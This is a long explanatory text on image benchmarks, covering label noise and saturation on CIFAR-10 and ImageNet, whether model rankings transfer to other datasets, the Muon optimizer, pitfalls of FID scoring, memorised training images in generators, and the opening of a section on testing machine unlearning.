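On CIFAR-10, the best network in the 2019 study by Recht and colleagues scored 98.4%. Google's Vision Transformer reached 99.5% in 2020 after pretraining on about 300 million other images. A perfect classifier would hardly score higher, because some of the test set's labels are wrong. The Vision Transformer scored about 94.5% on CIFAR-100, where checkers rejected nearly 6% of the labels, so differences between the top scores on that test are not much more informative.

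ImageNet's original labels have the same problem. If about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, a model that never repeated a wrong label could score no more than 88%. CoCa, another pretrained Google model, reached 91.0% in 2022. On that estimate, some of its score came from repeating the labellers' mistakes.

Scores on COCO and Places365 had more room for improvement. A detector called Co-DETR reached a mean average precision of 66 on COCO in 2023, and strong networks of that period classified about 60% of Places365 images correctly. Later models may have scored higher. The highest achievable scores are also harder to estimate for these datasets, because COCO's outlines are coarse and many Places365 photographs fit more than one category.

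A saturated dataset can still be useful if the test limits a resource such as training data or computation. CIFAR-10 no longer separates the best pretrained models, but it can show which of two methods learns more from 50,000 images, or which reaches 94% accuracy with less computation. A harder or newer set of images is better for comparing pretrained models.

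## Whether a result on a small dataset carries over to others

Researchers who test a method on CIFAR-10 usually hope to learn something about other images and larger networks. Models often rank in the same order of accuracy on another dataset, at least when both datasets are collections of photographs from the web, but the accuracy figures themselves almost always change. A technique, such as a new way of adjusting the weights, may help on one dataset and do nothing on the next, so it needs to be tested on each.

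An accuracy figure depends on the dataset as much as on the model. Accuracy fell by several points even on the new CIFAR-10 test set, and a change of task can change it much more. EfficientNet V2, a strong image network, scores about 85% on ImageNet. It scored about 60% when Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, trained it on a dataset with as many classes but much noisier labels. Accuracy can also rise, as Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* Every model they tried that scored over 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% at sorting satellite photographs into ten kinds of land use.

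### The order of the models

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that scores don't hold up elsewhere. He argues that benchmarks drove progress anyway because model rankings do hold up, and he calls these rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks. He writes that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that the order on ImageNet carries over well to many other datasets.

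Many of those other datasets resemble ImageNet, so a result that holds across them might not hold on less similar data. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot to match ImageNet in size and differ from it in almost everything else. They started from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web, and listed the WordNet nouns in the captions. They removed nouns that overlapped with ImageNet's classes, had too few pictures or were likely to retrieve pornography. They then kept the 1,000 nouns that best matched their pictures and captions, with 1,000 training pictures for each.

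Programs did all the matching, and nobody checked the labels. The classes are an arbitrary mix, including "cleats" and "batter", whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. A network trained to tell the two collections apart was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known kinds of network, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), on ImageNot from random weights. The networks ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet, and the relative gains matched too. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, though accuracy was lower on ImageNot, at roughly 60% and 40% compared with 85% and 57% on ImageNet.

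Anyone who knows how the networks are expected to rank can accidentally produce that ranking by tuning a network for longer when it ranks too low. To prevent this, the researchers started from each network's published ImageNet settings and fixed the number of tuning runs per network in advance. They could widen the range of settings only if a network failed to train, and then had to do so for every network.

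They also trained the nine networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights, three times each. The order was the same on average, but the results of most of the best networks overlapped. CIFAR-10 can therefore show that a modern network is better than AlexNet, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two modern ones. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours of processor time, compared with 800 for ImageNot.

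The exact match on ImageNot is impressive, but the choice of networks made it more likely. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential networks, judging popularity partly by whether the main software libraries included them. A design that did well on ImageNet and badly everywhere else would probably not have become popular, so their sample may leave out the cases in which the order changes. Despite its differences from ImageNet, ImageNot also consists of pictures that people had put on the web.

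### Photographs taken for a practical purpose

Fang and colleagues chose six datasets, each made up of pictures taken for a particular job. Four came from popular Kaggle competitions. They tested 19 models that had already been trained on ImageNet, with accuracies there between 57% and 83%. They fine-tuned each model on the new pictures, meaning they continued training from the existing weights, and tried many settings to get the best result from each one.

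Across all 19 models, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to do better on the new tasks. But much of that trend came from AlexNet and other weak models. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the trend nearly disappeared on four of the six datasets. The last column below gives the slope of the fitted line, as the gain on the new task per ten points on ImageNet. All tasks are scored from 0 to 100.

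| Dataset | Task | Training images | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in front of an automatic camera | 14,071 | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose diseases of cassava plants | 17,118 | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 2,930 | 0.1 |
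| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 21,600 | 0.0 |

These slopes are rough estimates, because each line is fitted to fewer than 19 models and none of the correlations exceeds 0.44. The melanoma result also depends on the measure used. Plain accuracy followed the ImageNet order more closely than the competition's own score did.

A flat line can also mean that a task is saturated. This probably explains EuroSAT, where most of the models scored over 99%, but it doesn't explain the eye photographs. The competition's score measures agreement with clinicians' grades, with 1 for perfect agreement and larger deductions for larger mistakes. The winning team reached 0.936 by combining several models, altering the training pictures more heavily and adding data from an earlier competition with 88,702 images.

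When Fang and colleagues trained their own models with larger pictures, more alterations and the extra data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Stronger changes to colour and shape in the training pictures alone raised the score by about 0.03. There was plenty of room to improve scores, but not by using a newer or deeper network.

The cassava competition gives some independent support. Its winner reported accuracies of 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for MobileNet and 88.8% for a Vision Transformer. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, did about as well as the others. Combining the models raised accuracy to 91.3%.

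### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of models. Both studies found that AlexNet is worse than modern networks, and a line fitted to a wide range of models will slope upwards even if the best ones are indistinguishable. But the range can't be the whole explanation, because on ImageNot the order also held among the better networks.

The training methods also differed, since Salaudeen and Hardt started from random weights and Fang and colleagues from pretrained models. Fine-tuning pretrained models doesn't by itself remove the link with ImageNet accuracy, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they fine-tuned their models on CIFAR-10 using the same procedure as for the practical datasets. They also cite a study of 500 networks by Tuggener and colleagues, which included several datasets not taken from the web. In that study, ImageNet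 accuracy was a poor guide to the results of networks trained from random weights and a better one for pretrained networks.

The remaining possible explanation is the datasets themselves. An earlier study led by Kornblith had found that better ImageNet models gave consistent gains on 12 datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 had been collected from the web, often through Flickr or Google searches. ImageNot also comes from the web. Differences in the number of classes, the number of training pictures or network size didn't explain why the six practical datasets behaved differently from the 12.

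The six datasets look less like ImageNet according to FID, which compares two sets of images using a neural network's features. But visual similarity doesn't reliably predict whether better ImageNet models will help on a particular dataset. They helped with microscope images of proteins but hardly helped with photographs of cassava leaves in a field, even though the leaves look much more like ImageNet's photographs.

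Dataset size may also affect whether a ranking of networks carries over. ImageNot has a million training pictures, more than 20 times as many as the largest of the six practical datasets, and a large network trained from random weights needs many pictures to show its advantage. Salaudeen and Hardt note that when Kornblith's group trained networks this way on small, old datasets, the ImageNet ranking didn't fully carry over, though the correlation with ImageNet was still strong.

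A model's results on the other practical datasets were often the best guide to its results on a given one. On five of the six, its average score on the others predicted its performance better than ImageNet accuracy alone. EuroSAT was again the exception. Someone choosing a network for factory inspection would therefore probably learn more from results on two or three small industrial datasets than from small differences in ImageNet accuracy.

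Hardt limits his own argument in a different way, noting that one model pretrained on the web may rank above another simply because it was trained on more pictures like those in the test. He recommends fine-tuning all the models on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which reduces this advantage. He also warns that rankings averaged over many tasks are less stable, since adding weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

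### A technique that worked at larger scale

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. The proposed change to that layer is then also a matrix, G, which can be written as

G = USVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of the change along each of them. Muon drops the strengths and applies UVᵀ instead, so the layer changes by about the same amount in every direction. For example, strengths of 10 and 0.1 both become about 1. This may help the network to learn rare patterns that stronger ones would otherwise swamp, but that explanation is a conjecture. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications that brings the strengths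 to between about 0.7 and 1.3, according to the blogger lucaslingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the Muon optimizer cut the time needed to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. It also improved the speed record for training a small language model by a factor of 1.35 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-style model as fast as possible. The blogger varunneal writes that Muon was developed in this contest, so its success on language models can't simply be credited to a test on CIFAR-10.

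Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used Muon to train Moonlight, a language model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company's researchers had to add weight decay and carefully adjust the size of the updates to different parts of the network. Other developers have since used Muon, and varunneal lists Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 among the large models trained with it.

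*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the most direct large-scale comparison of the optimizers. The researchers used each optimizer to train two language models, one with 30 billion weights (3 billion active at a time) on three trillion tokens and one with 72 billion weights (8 billion active) on one trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models, and its results kept improving as the researchers processed more text per training step, while AdamW's did not. AdamW was still better for one type of layer. The original instructions for Muon, in *Muon optimizer*, already recommended AdamW for the input and output layers.

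It is less clear how much computation Muon saves. According to lucaslingle, Moonshot's researchers reported that it roughly halved the computation needed. The blogger calwoo, in notes also titled *Muon*, summarises a 2025 study in which Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW more thoroughly. They found that Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and projected that the advantage would vanish above 7 billion. The good results at 30 and 72 billion are some evidence against that projection, but better test scores don't directly show how much computation was saved, and models with few active weights may behave differently.

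The extra computation Muon requires also changes with scale. In theory, Muon adds about 0.5% to the computation for a model with 405 billion weights. *Dion* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Muon, points out that existing software spreads the network over many processors and repeats some of the work on them. A researcher training on CIFAR-10 with a single processor would not encounter this problem.

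Muon shows that a technique tested on small tasks can be useful on very large ones, but it is weak evidence that the next technique will be, because people remember Muon because it succeeded. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* warns that not all the tricks behind the contest's records will work at larger scales. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* treats the CIFAR-10 record as a useful proxy for work on much larger models because the task is well defined and people have put some effort into optimising it, but not too much. These are good reasons to use the record to compare how well AI systems do research, but they don't show that the resulting tricks carry over.

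### A technique that did not carry over

Fang and colleagues documented a failure with AugMix, which trains a network on blends of randomly altered copies of each picture. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one pretrained using AugMix and one pretrained using RandAugment, which applies a random series of alterations. They fine-tuned all three networks on the camera-trap photographs in three ways.

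| Pretraining on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Camera traps, ordinary fine-tuning | Camera traps, AugMix fine-tuning | Camera traps, RandAugment fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| RandAugment | 78.8% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 73.8% |

AugMix pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.4 points but lowered it on the camera-trap pictures by 0.4 to 1.2 points. With about 15,000 test pictures, the smallest of these losses could easily be chance. On the eye photographs, AugMix pretraining helped slightly in one comparison and hurt slightly in two. The safest reading is that the gain on ImageNet did not carry over to either task. RandAugment pretraining did improve accuracy on the camera-trap pictures, by 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3 points in three comparisons, so even similar techniques need to be tested separately.

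### Testing transfer cheaply

Before running experiments, researchers should write down what they expect the technique to do. The plan should name the datasets, the networks, the number of tuning runs for each method, the number of seeds, the smallest gain that would count as success and the result that would count as failure. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) explains that psychology researchers register such plans to stop themselves from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The fixed tuning limits in the ImageNot experiment served the same purpose.

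A second dataset used to check a result should come from a different source. CIFAR-100 is a poor choice after CIFAR-10 because its pictures came from the same searches. SVHN looks very different but leaves little room for improvement. Camera-trap photographs are better, and a few thousand pictures from the intended use are better still. Finding a well-tuned published result first helps to check that improvement is possible.

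Whether a result holds for a larger network needs a separate test. Both methods being compared need to be retuned at the new size, and they should get the same computing time. In his first comparison of Muon and AdamW, lucaslingle gave both the same number of training steps, although each step takes longer with Muon. He corrected this in a follow-up to *AdamW or Muon?* and moved to a larger model. If the budget allows, testing three sizes is better than testing two, because three can show whether the gain is shrinking.

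Suppose a new technique raises ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 95.4%. The researcher predicts a gain of at least 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 with a network that takes four times as long to train, and at least 0.5 points on camera-trap photographs with either network. Testing these predictions requires three new combinations of network and dataset. Each combination needs 30 runs if the new technique and the baseline each get ten tuning runs and five final runs.

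A standard CIFAR-10 run takes seven minutes on an A100, so the larger network would take 28 minutes. If the camera-trap runs take 20 minutes with the small network and 80 with the large one, the whole test takes 30 × (28 + 20 + 80) = 3,840 minutes, or 64 hours. At two dollars an hour, it costs $128.

If the gain falls to 0.1 points with the larger network, the technique may only make up for the small network's weaknesses, and anyone who can run the larger network has little reason to use the technique. If the gain holds on CIFAR-10 with both networks but disappears on the camera-trap pictures, the researcher should claim an improvement only for pictures like CIFAR-10's. Trying five more datasets until one shows a gain would defeat the purpose of the written prediction.

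A written prediction doesn't protect against faulty data. Camera traps take several frames in a row whenever something moves, so a random split can put nearly identical pictures of the same deer in both the training and test sets. All frames from one burst have to go into the same set.

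## Scoring image generators

There is no correct answer to check a generated picture against, so researchers compare a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A lower FID means the two sets are more alike in the features that one particular network extracts from them.

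### Calculating FID

On CIFAR-10, the generator produces 50,000 images. A program enlarges these and the 50,000 training images to 299 by 299 pixels and runs both sets through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The program records only the 2,048 numbers, known as features, that the network calculates for each image just before classifying it.

For each set, the program then works out the average of every feature and how the features vary together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, or bell curve, in 2,048 dimensions. The last step is to calculate the distance between the two Gaussians:

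FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of averages, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe the variation, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Half of this comes from the difference in means and half from the difference in standard deviations, but a reader can't tell that from the total alone.

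FID also does not measure any difference that leaves the averages and covariances unchanged. If half the images in a set have a feature value of −1 and the other half have 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is at distance zero from this set, although most of the curve's values lie between −1 and 1, where the set has none.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging CelebA pictures. They added noise, blurred the faces, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled the pictures and replaced some with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased. The Inception Score, the usual measure until then, fluctuated or stayed flat in some of the tests. It is higher when a classifier can confidently sort the generated pictures into many different classes, and it doesn't use the real pictures.

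Researchers follow the same procedure for CelebA, except that they usually crop and shrink the faces before training a generator. An FID for faces 64 pixels wide is not comparable with one for faces 256 pixels wide, so a paper needs to state the crop and the size.

### COCO captions as prompts

COCO's captions can serve as prompts for text-to-image generators. In the usual test, researchers draw 30,000 captions from the 2014 validation set, generate one picture for each and calculate the FID between these pictures and real COCO photographs. Researchers call the result "zero-shot" if the generator was not trained on COCO's own training set, though the web pictures it was trained on may still have included the COCO photographs.

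This FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its caption. If all 30,000 pictures were shuffled, so that the prompt about a dog had a picture of a pizza, the score would stay the same. It also depends on how closely the pictures as a group resemble COCO's amateur snapshots, so a generator that turns every prompt into a glossy studio photograph can get a worse score even if users prefer its pictures.

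Researchers therefore usually add the CLIP Score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. As *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) explains, the score is the cosine of the angle between the list for the picture, E_I, and the list for the prompt, E_C:

CLIP Score = (E_I · E_C) / (‖E_I‖ ‖E_C‖)

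Two lists of numbers that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The reported figure is the average over all generated pictures, so a few that don't match their prompts hardly affect it.

### Sample size, resizing and compression

An FID calculated from a limited number of pictures is too high on average. Each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them make the two sets look further apart than they are. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the effect on two StyleGAN2 generators, one trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, and the other on the cat pictures in the LSUN dataset.

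| Pictures compared | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real, 5,000 generated | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 real, 10,000 generated | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 real, 50,000 generated | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| All real, 50,000 generated | 5.14 | 7.83 |

The score more than halves across the rows, although the generators are the same in each. Even real photographs don't score zero. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) reports an FID of 5.2 between two separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A score of 5.2 could therefore come from a perfect generator if it was measured with 10,000 images, but not if it was measured with 50,000.

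Using the same number of images for every generator removes most of this problem. Some of it remains because the size of the error also depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020. According to *TRIG* (2026), they also derived a corrected version of FID.

FID also depends on the software used to calculate it. The PyTorch and TensorFlow frameworks supply copies of Inception-v3 with different weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for the face generator with the TensorFlow copy and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy. Somebody who compared a rival's published score with their own, calculated using the other copy, could mistake the difference for a big improvement.

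Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found similar effects from resizing. To shrink a picture properly, a program has to average over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces. Several popular libraries use only a few of them by default, which leaves jagged edges. The researchers shrank the same real FFHQ portraits from 1,024 to 299 pixels in different ways. The FID between sets made by two methods that averaged properly was 0.64, but between a set made by a proper method and one made by PyTorch's default it was 4.36.

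A StyleGAN2 face generator scored 2.98 when Parmar and colleagues shrank both the real and generated pictures properly, but 7.45 when they used PyTorch's method for the generated pictures only. The scores of recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than one point. The two sets of pictures can easily be shrunk differently if one group publishes the feature statistics of the real pictures and another group uses them with its own software.

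JPEG compression, which most people never notice, has an even larger effect. Saving the real portraits at 256 pixels with a common library's default JPEG quality gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals. Compression can also improve a score. LSUN's church pictures are JPEGs, and the FID of a generator trained on them fell from 4.00 to 3.48 when the researchers saved its output as slightly compressed JPEGs.

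Shrinking an image with a poor method skips pixels. This doesn't affect CIFAR-10 images, which have to be enlarged for Inception, but it does affect CelebA when researchers shrink the faces for training, because the resizing method changes the pictures that the generator learns to imitate. In a test on FFHQ, StyleGAN2 scored between 4.8 and 5.1 when trained on badly shrunk portraits and a worse 6.2 when trained on properly shrunk ones. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the proper method keeps more detail, which makes the task harder.

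The safest approach is to score every generator in a comparison with the same program, such as the clean-fid library. If only a published score is available for one of the generators, the others must be scored with the same number of images, reference set, copy of Inception and resizing method.

### What the Inception features measure

Inception-v3 learned its features by training to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't include faces or people. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of a generated portrait with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face, in places where the classifier had detected an ImageNet object such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

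The researchers then tried to lower the FID without improving the pictures. They generated 250,000 portraits and assigned each a weight, choosing the weights to minimize the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 of the portraits at random, using the weights as probabilities. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, although the generator had not changed. Portraits with high and low weights looked equally good, and both groups included obvious failures.

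When the same two sets were measured with CLIP's features instead of Inception's, the distance fell by only 4.3%, compared with 66% for the ordinary FID. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from matching the seat belts and bow ties in the real portraits. Matching only how often each ImageNet class was the classifier's first guess had already lowered the FID by 11%.

A generator can achieve a better FID by accident, without producing better pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Projected FastGAN uses a discriminator built on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at similar FIDs and found many more distorted faces in Projected FastGAN's output. They think the pretrained network leads the generator to copy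 the features detected by Inception, the network used to compute FID.

They still consider FID reliable for tracking a training run or comparing settings of one generator. It becomes unreliable when two generators differ in design or pretraining data, as they do in most published comparisons. CelebA probably has the same weakness as FFHQ, since it also consists of faces. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles are much closer to ImageNet's classes.

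### Comparing FID with human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran the largest comparison of automatic scores with human judgement until then. They collected 100,000 pictures from each of 41 generators, 13 trained on CIFAR-10 and the rest on ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN's bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. The researchers ranked the generators by how often people got it wrong.

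A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. People found the output of diffusion models hardest to tell from real pictures on every dataset except FFHQ, where GANs did about equally well. However, GANs often had the better FID.

FID agreed fairly well with the human ranking on CIFAR-10, but no common score based on Inception's features did so on the three datasets of larger images. Checking FID only on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this disagreement with human judgment.

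A lack of variety in the diffusion models' pictures doesn't explain why FID and the participants disagreed. It was a possible explanation because FID measures both realism and variety, while the participants judged only realism. But when Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet class, GigaGAN, one of the GANs, was further from the variety of the real pictures than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID.

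Jayasumana and colleagues reported a similar failure on COCO in 2024. They took a text-to-image generator that refines its pictures over many steps and made a worse version by stopping it early. Human raters clearly preferred the full version's pictures, but the shortened version had the better FID.

### Replacements for FID

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same Inception features as the FID but compares the two sets with a different formula. It is no harder to manipulate, since the reweighted portraits that lowered the FID by 66% lowered the KID by 87%. Stein and colleagues found that the two kinds of distance rank generators almost identically when they use the same features, so the choice of features matters far more than the choice of formula.

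Jayasumana and colleagues changed both. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP's features and the maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on the average similarity between pairs of pictures:

MMD² = (similarity within the real set) + (similarity within the generated set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If the three averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the sets are alike, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The features don't need to follow a bell curve.

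But according to Stein and colleagues, CLIP concentrates on a few main objects, probably because captions rarely mention texture or fine detail. They compared several networks and recommend DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled pictures and responds to a picture's whole layout as well as its main objects. They found a smaller version of CLIP and a network called SwAV less suitable, though Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had named both as reasonable alternatives a year earlier.

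The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features matched the participants' judgements much better. Its main weakness is that it rewards realism more than variety. The study included two versions of one ImageNet generator, the second with a setting that pushes each picture towards a typical example of its class. The second version's pictures fooled more people but were much less varied. It ranked below the ordinary version on the DINOv2 distance but still scored very well. Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because it matched the judgements they had collected, so its advantage may be smaller on new kinds of generator.

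FID, CMMD and the DINOv2 distance all combine realism and variety in one number. As *CADMA* (2026) points out, a better score therefore doesn't show whether a generator's pictures are more realistic or more varied. Precision and recall are meant to measure the two separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features lie close to those of real pictures, and recall is the share of real pictures with generated ones close by. A generator that produces only perfect frogs would have high precision and low recall on CIFAR-10. But Stein and colleagues found that generators with high precision didn't reliably produce pictures that fooled people, and that recall measured more than variety.

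### The mismatch in SVHN

SVHN's test set doesn't contain the same kind of pictures as its training set, though it should. Xiao and colleagues found this by calculating the FID between sets of 10,000 real pictures.

| Sets compared | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN-Remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and other training images | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Training images and test images | 16.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

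The pictures in SVHN's test set appear simpler on the whole than those in its training set. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test pictures cover only part of the range of the training pictures, but more densely. This difference has little effect on classifiers, which may be why nobody noticed it for twelve years after the dataset appeared.

It does distort the scores of generators that assign a probability to every possible picture, such as diffusion models. Researchers test these by the probability they give to unseen pictures, usually expressed in bits per dimension. This is the average number of bits needed to store each pixel value when the model is used to compress a picture. An SVHN picture has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, so a model that needs 2 bits per value could compress it from 3,072 bytes to 768.

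SVHN's test pictures are easier than its training pictures, so a model can do better on them without being exceptionally good at handling new data. A model normally does slightly better on its training pictures than on new ones, but a diffusion model that Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN did much better on the test pictures, which it had never seen.

FID is less affected because researchers usually compare generated pictures with the training set. Comparing them with the SVHN test set instead is likely to give a poor score, since even the real training pictures have an FID of 16.7 against it. SVHN-Remix, the version in the last column, solves the problem by shuffling the training and test pictures together and dividing them again, while keeping the original size of each set and the number of examples of each digit. Results on it aren't comparable with older ones on the official split,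 so earlier models must be retrained for comparison.

### Copied training images

A program that outputs each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once has an FID of zero against the training set. Comparing its output with the test set wouldn't reveal the copying either. Xiao and colleagues report an FID of 5.2 between 10,000 training images and the test images, and the same FID between those 10,000 and other training images, so copies score as well as new photographs would.

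Real generators copy some of their training images too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training set. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that these models generated just over a million images (2²⁰) in total, and that the researchers identified 1,280 memorised training images, or 2.6% of the training set. Other models from the 2023 study had FIDs below 3.5, among the 30 best on CIFAR-10 at the time, so copying on this scale is compatible with a very good score.

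Finding the copies takes more than looking for the nearest training image. A picture that is mostly blue sky is close to many other pictures of sky without being a copy of any. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the distance to the nearest training image with the average distance to a group of near ones:

ratio = (distance to the nearest image) / (α × average distance to the n nearest images)

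The researcher sets the constant α. If α is 0.5, a generated car that is 0.02 away from the nearest training image and on average 0.10 away from its nearest neighbours has a ratio of 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.4. A generated sky that is 0.04 away from the nearest image and 0.045 away on average has a ratio of about 1.8. The car is probably a copy, because it is much closer to one training image than to the others. The sky is almost as close to its other neighbours as to the nearest one, probably because it is a plain picture.

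The count of 1,280 images is a minimum, because this method finds only copies that match almost pixel for pixel, and generating more pictures might have revealed more copies. Different models tended to memorise the same images, which suggests the cause lies in the dataset. Small training sets and repeated pictures both encourage memorisation, and CIFAR-10 is small and contains near-copies.

Stein and colleagues ran the same kind of search on their 41 generators. Most of those trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some images exactly. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on ImageNet, FFHQ or the bedrooms, though a few generated pictures closely resembled a training picture without matching its pixels. Results on CIFAR-10 therefore overstate how often generators trained on larger datasets copy, at least when those datasets contain few repeats.

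Stein and colleagues tested three automatic scores for memorisation on CIFAR-10 and found them unreliable. For two of the scores, they replaced the training set with the test set, which the generators could not have memorised. The results hardly changed, so these two scores must have been measuring something else. They recommend searching for copies directly and reporting the share of generated pictures that are copies next to the quality score. This takes manual work, because somebody has to choose the threshold and look at the matches. Searching for copies is also a useful check before and after any attempt to remove a person or a concept from a generator.

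### Current scores and newer tests

The best CIFAR-10 score in the 2017 paper by Heusel and colleagues was 24.8. A diffusion model called EDM reached 1.79 in 2022, and a fine-tuned version of it reached 1.30 in 2025. Later work may have gone lower, but there is little left to gain. Two sets of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images are 5.2 apart, and the error from a limited sample is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so two sets of 50,000 should be about 1 apart. At 1.30, a generator's pictures are nearly as close to the training images as new photographs from the same source would be, though a generator could score well below 1 by copying the training images.

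FID is still the dominant score of its kind, according to *CADMA*, and it remains useful for comparing methods on small datasets. For text-to-image generators, researchers add scores calculated for each picture separately. These include the CLIP Score, as well as ImageReward and PickScore, two networks trained to predict which pictures people prefer. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* cites experiments in which ImageReward matched human rankings better than FID on COCO or the CLIP Score did. But developers can also train a generator to raise its ImageReward score, and the score is then no longer an independent test.

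Other tests check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. GenEval, from 2023, uses short prompts about COCO's object categories, such as two clocks or a red bench. An object detector trained on COCO checks the objects, their number, their colours and their positions. By 2025 the best generators scored about 0.9 out of 1. In December of that year, its successor, GenEval 2, reported that GenEval was saturated and that GenEval's results for recent generators often differed from people's judgements.

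In a public arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees pictures from two unnamed generators and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a generator rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Ratings have no maximum, so an arena doesn't saturate in the way GenEval did, though the leaders can still be too close to separate. Voters may also prefer an attractive picture to one that follows the prompt, and they cannot tell whether a picture is a copy of somebody's photograph.

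## Testing whether a model has forgotten its data

Image generators can reproduce pictures they were trained on, and classifiers also retain information about individual images. If someone asks a company to delete their photograph, erasing the file doesn't change a network already trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to remove the photograph's influence without retraining the network from scratch. Researchers test an unlearning method by comparing the resulting network with one trained without the photograph. CIFAR-10 became the usual dataset for these tests because a network can be trained on it in minutes.

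### The retrained reference

The forget set contains the training images to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the unlearned model from the retrained reference.

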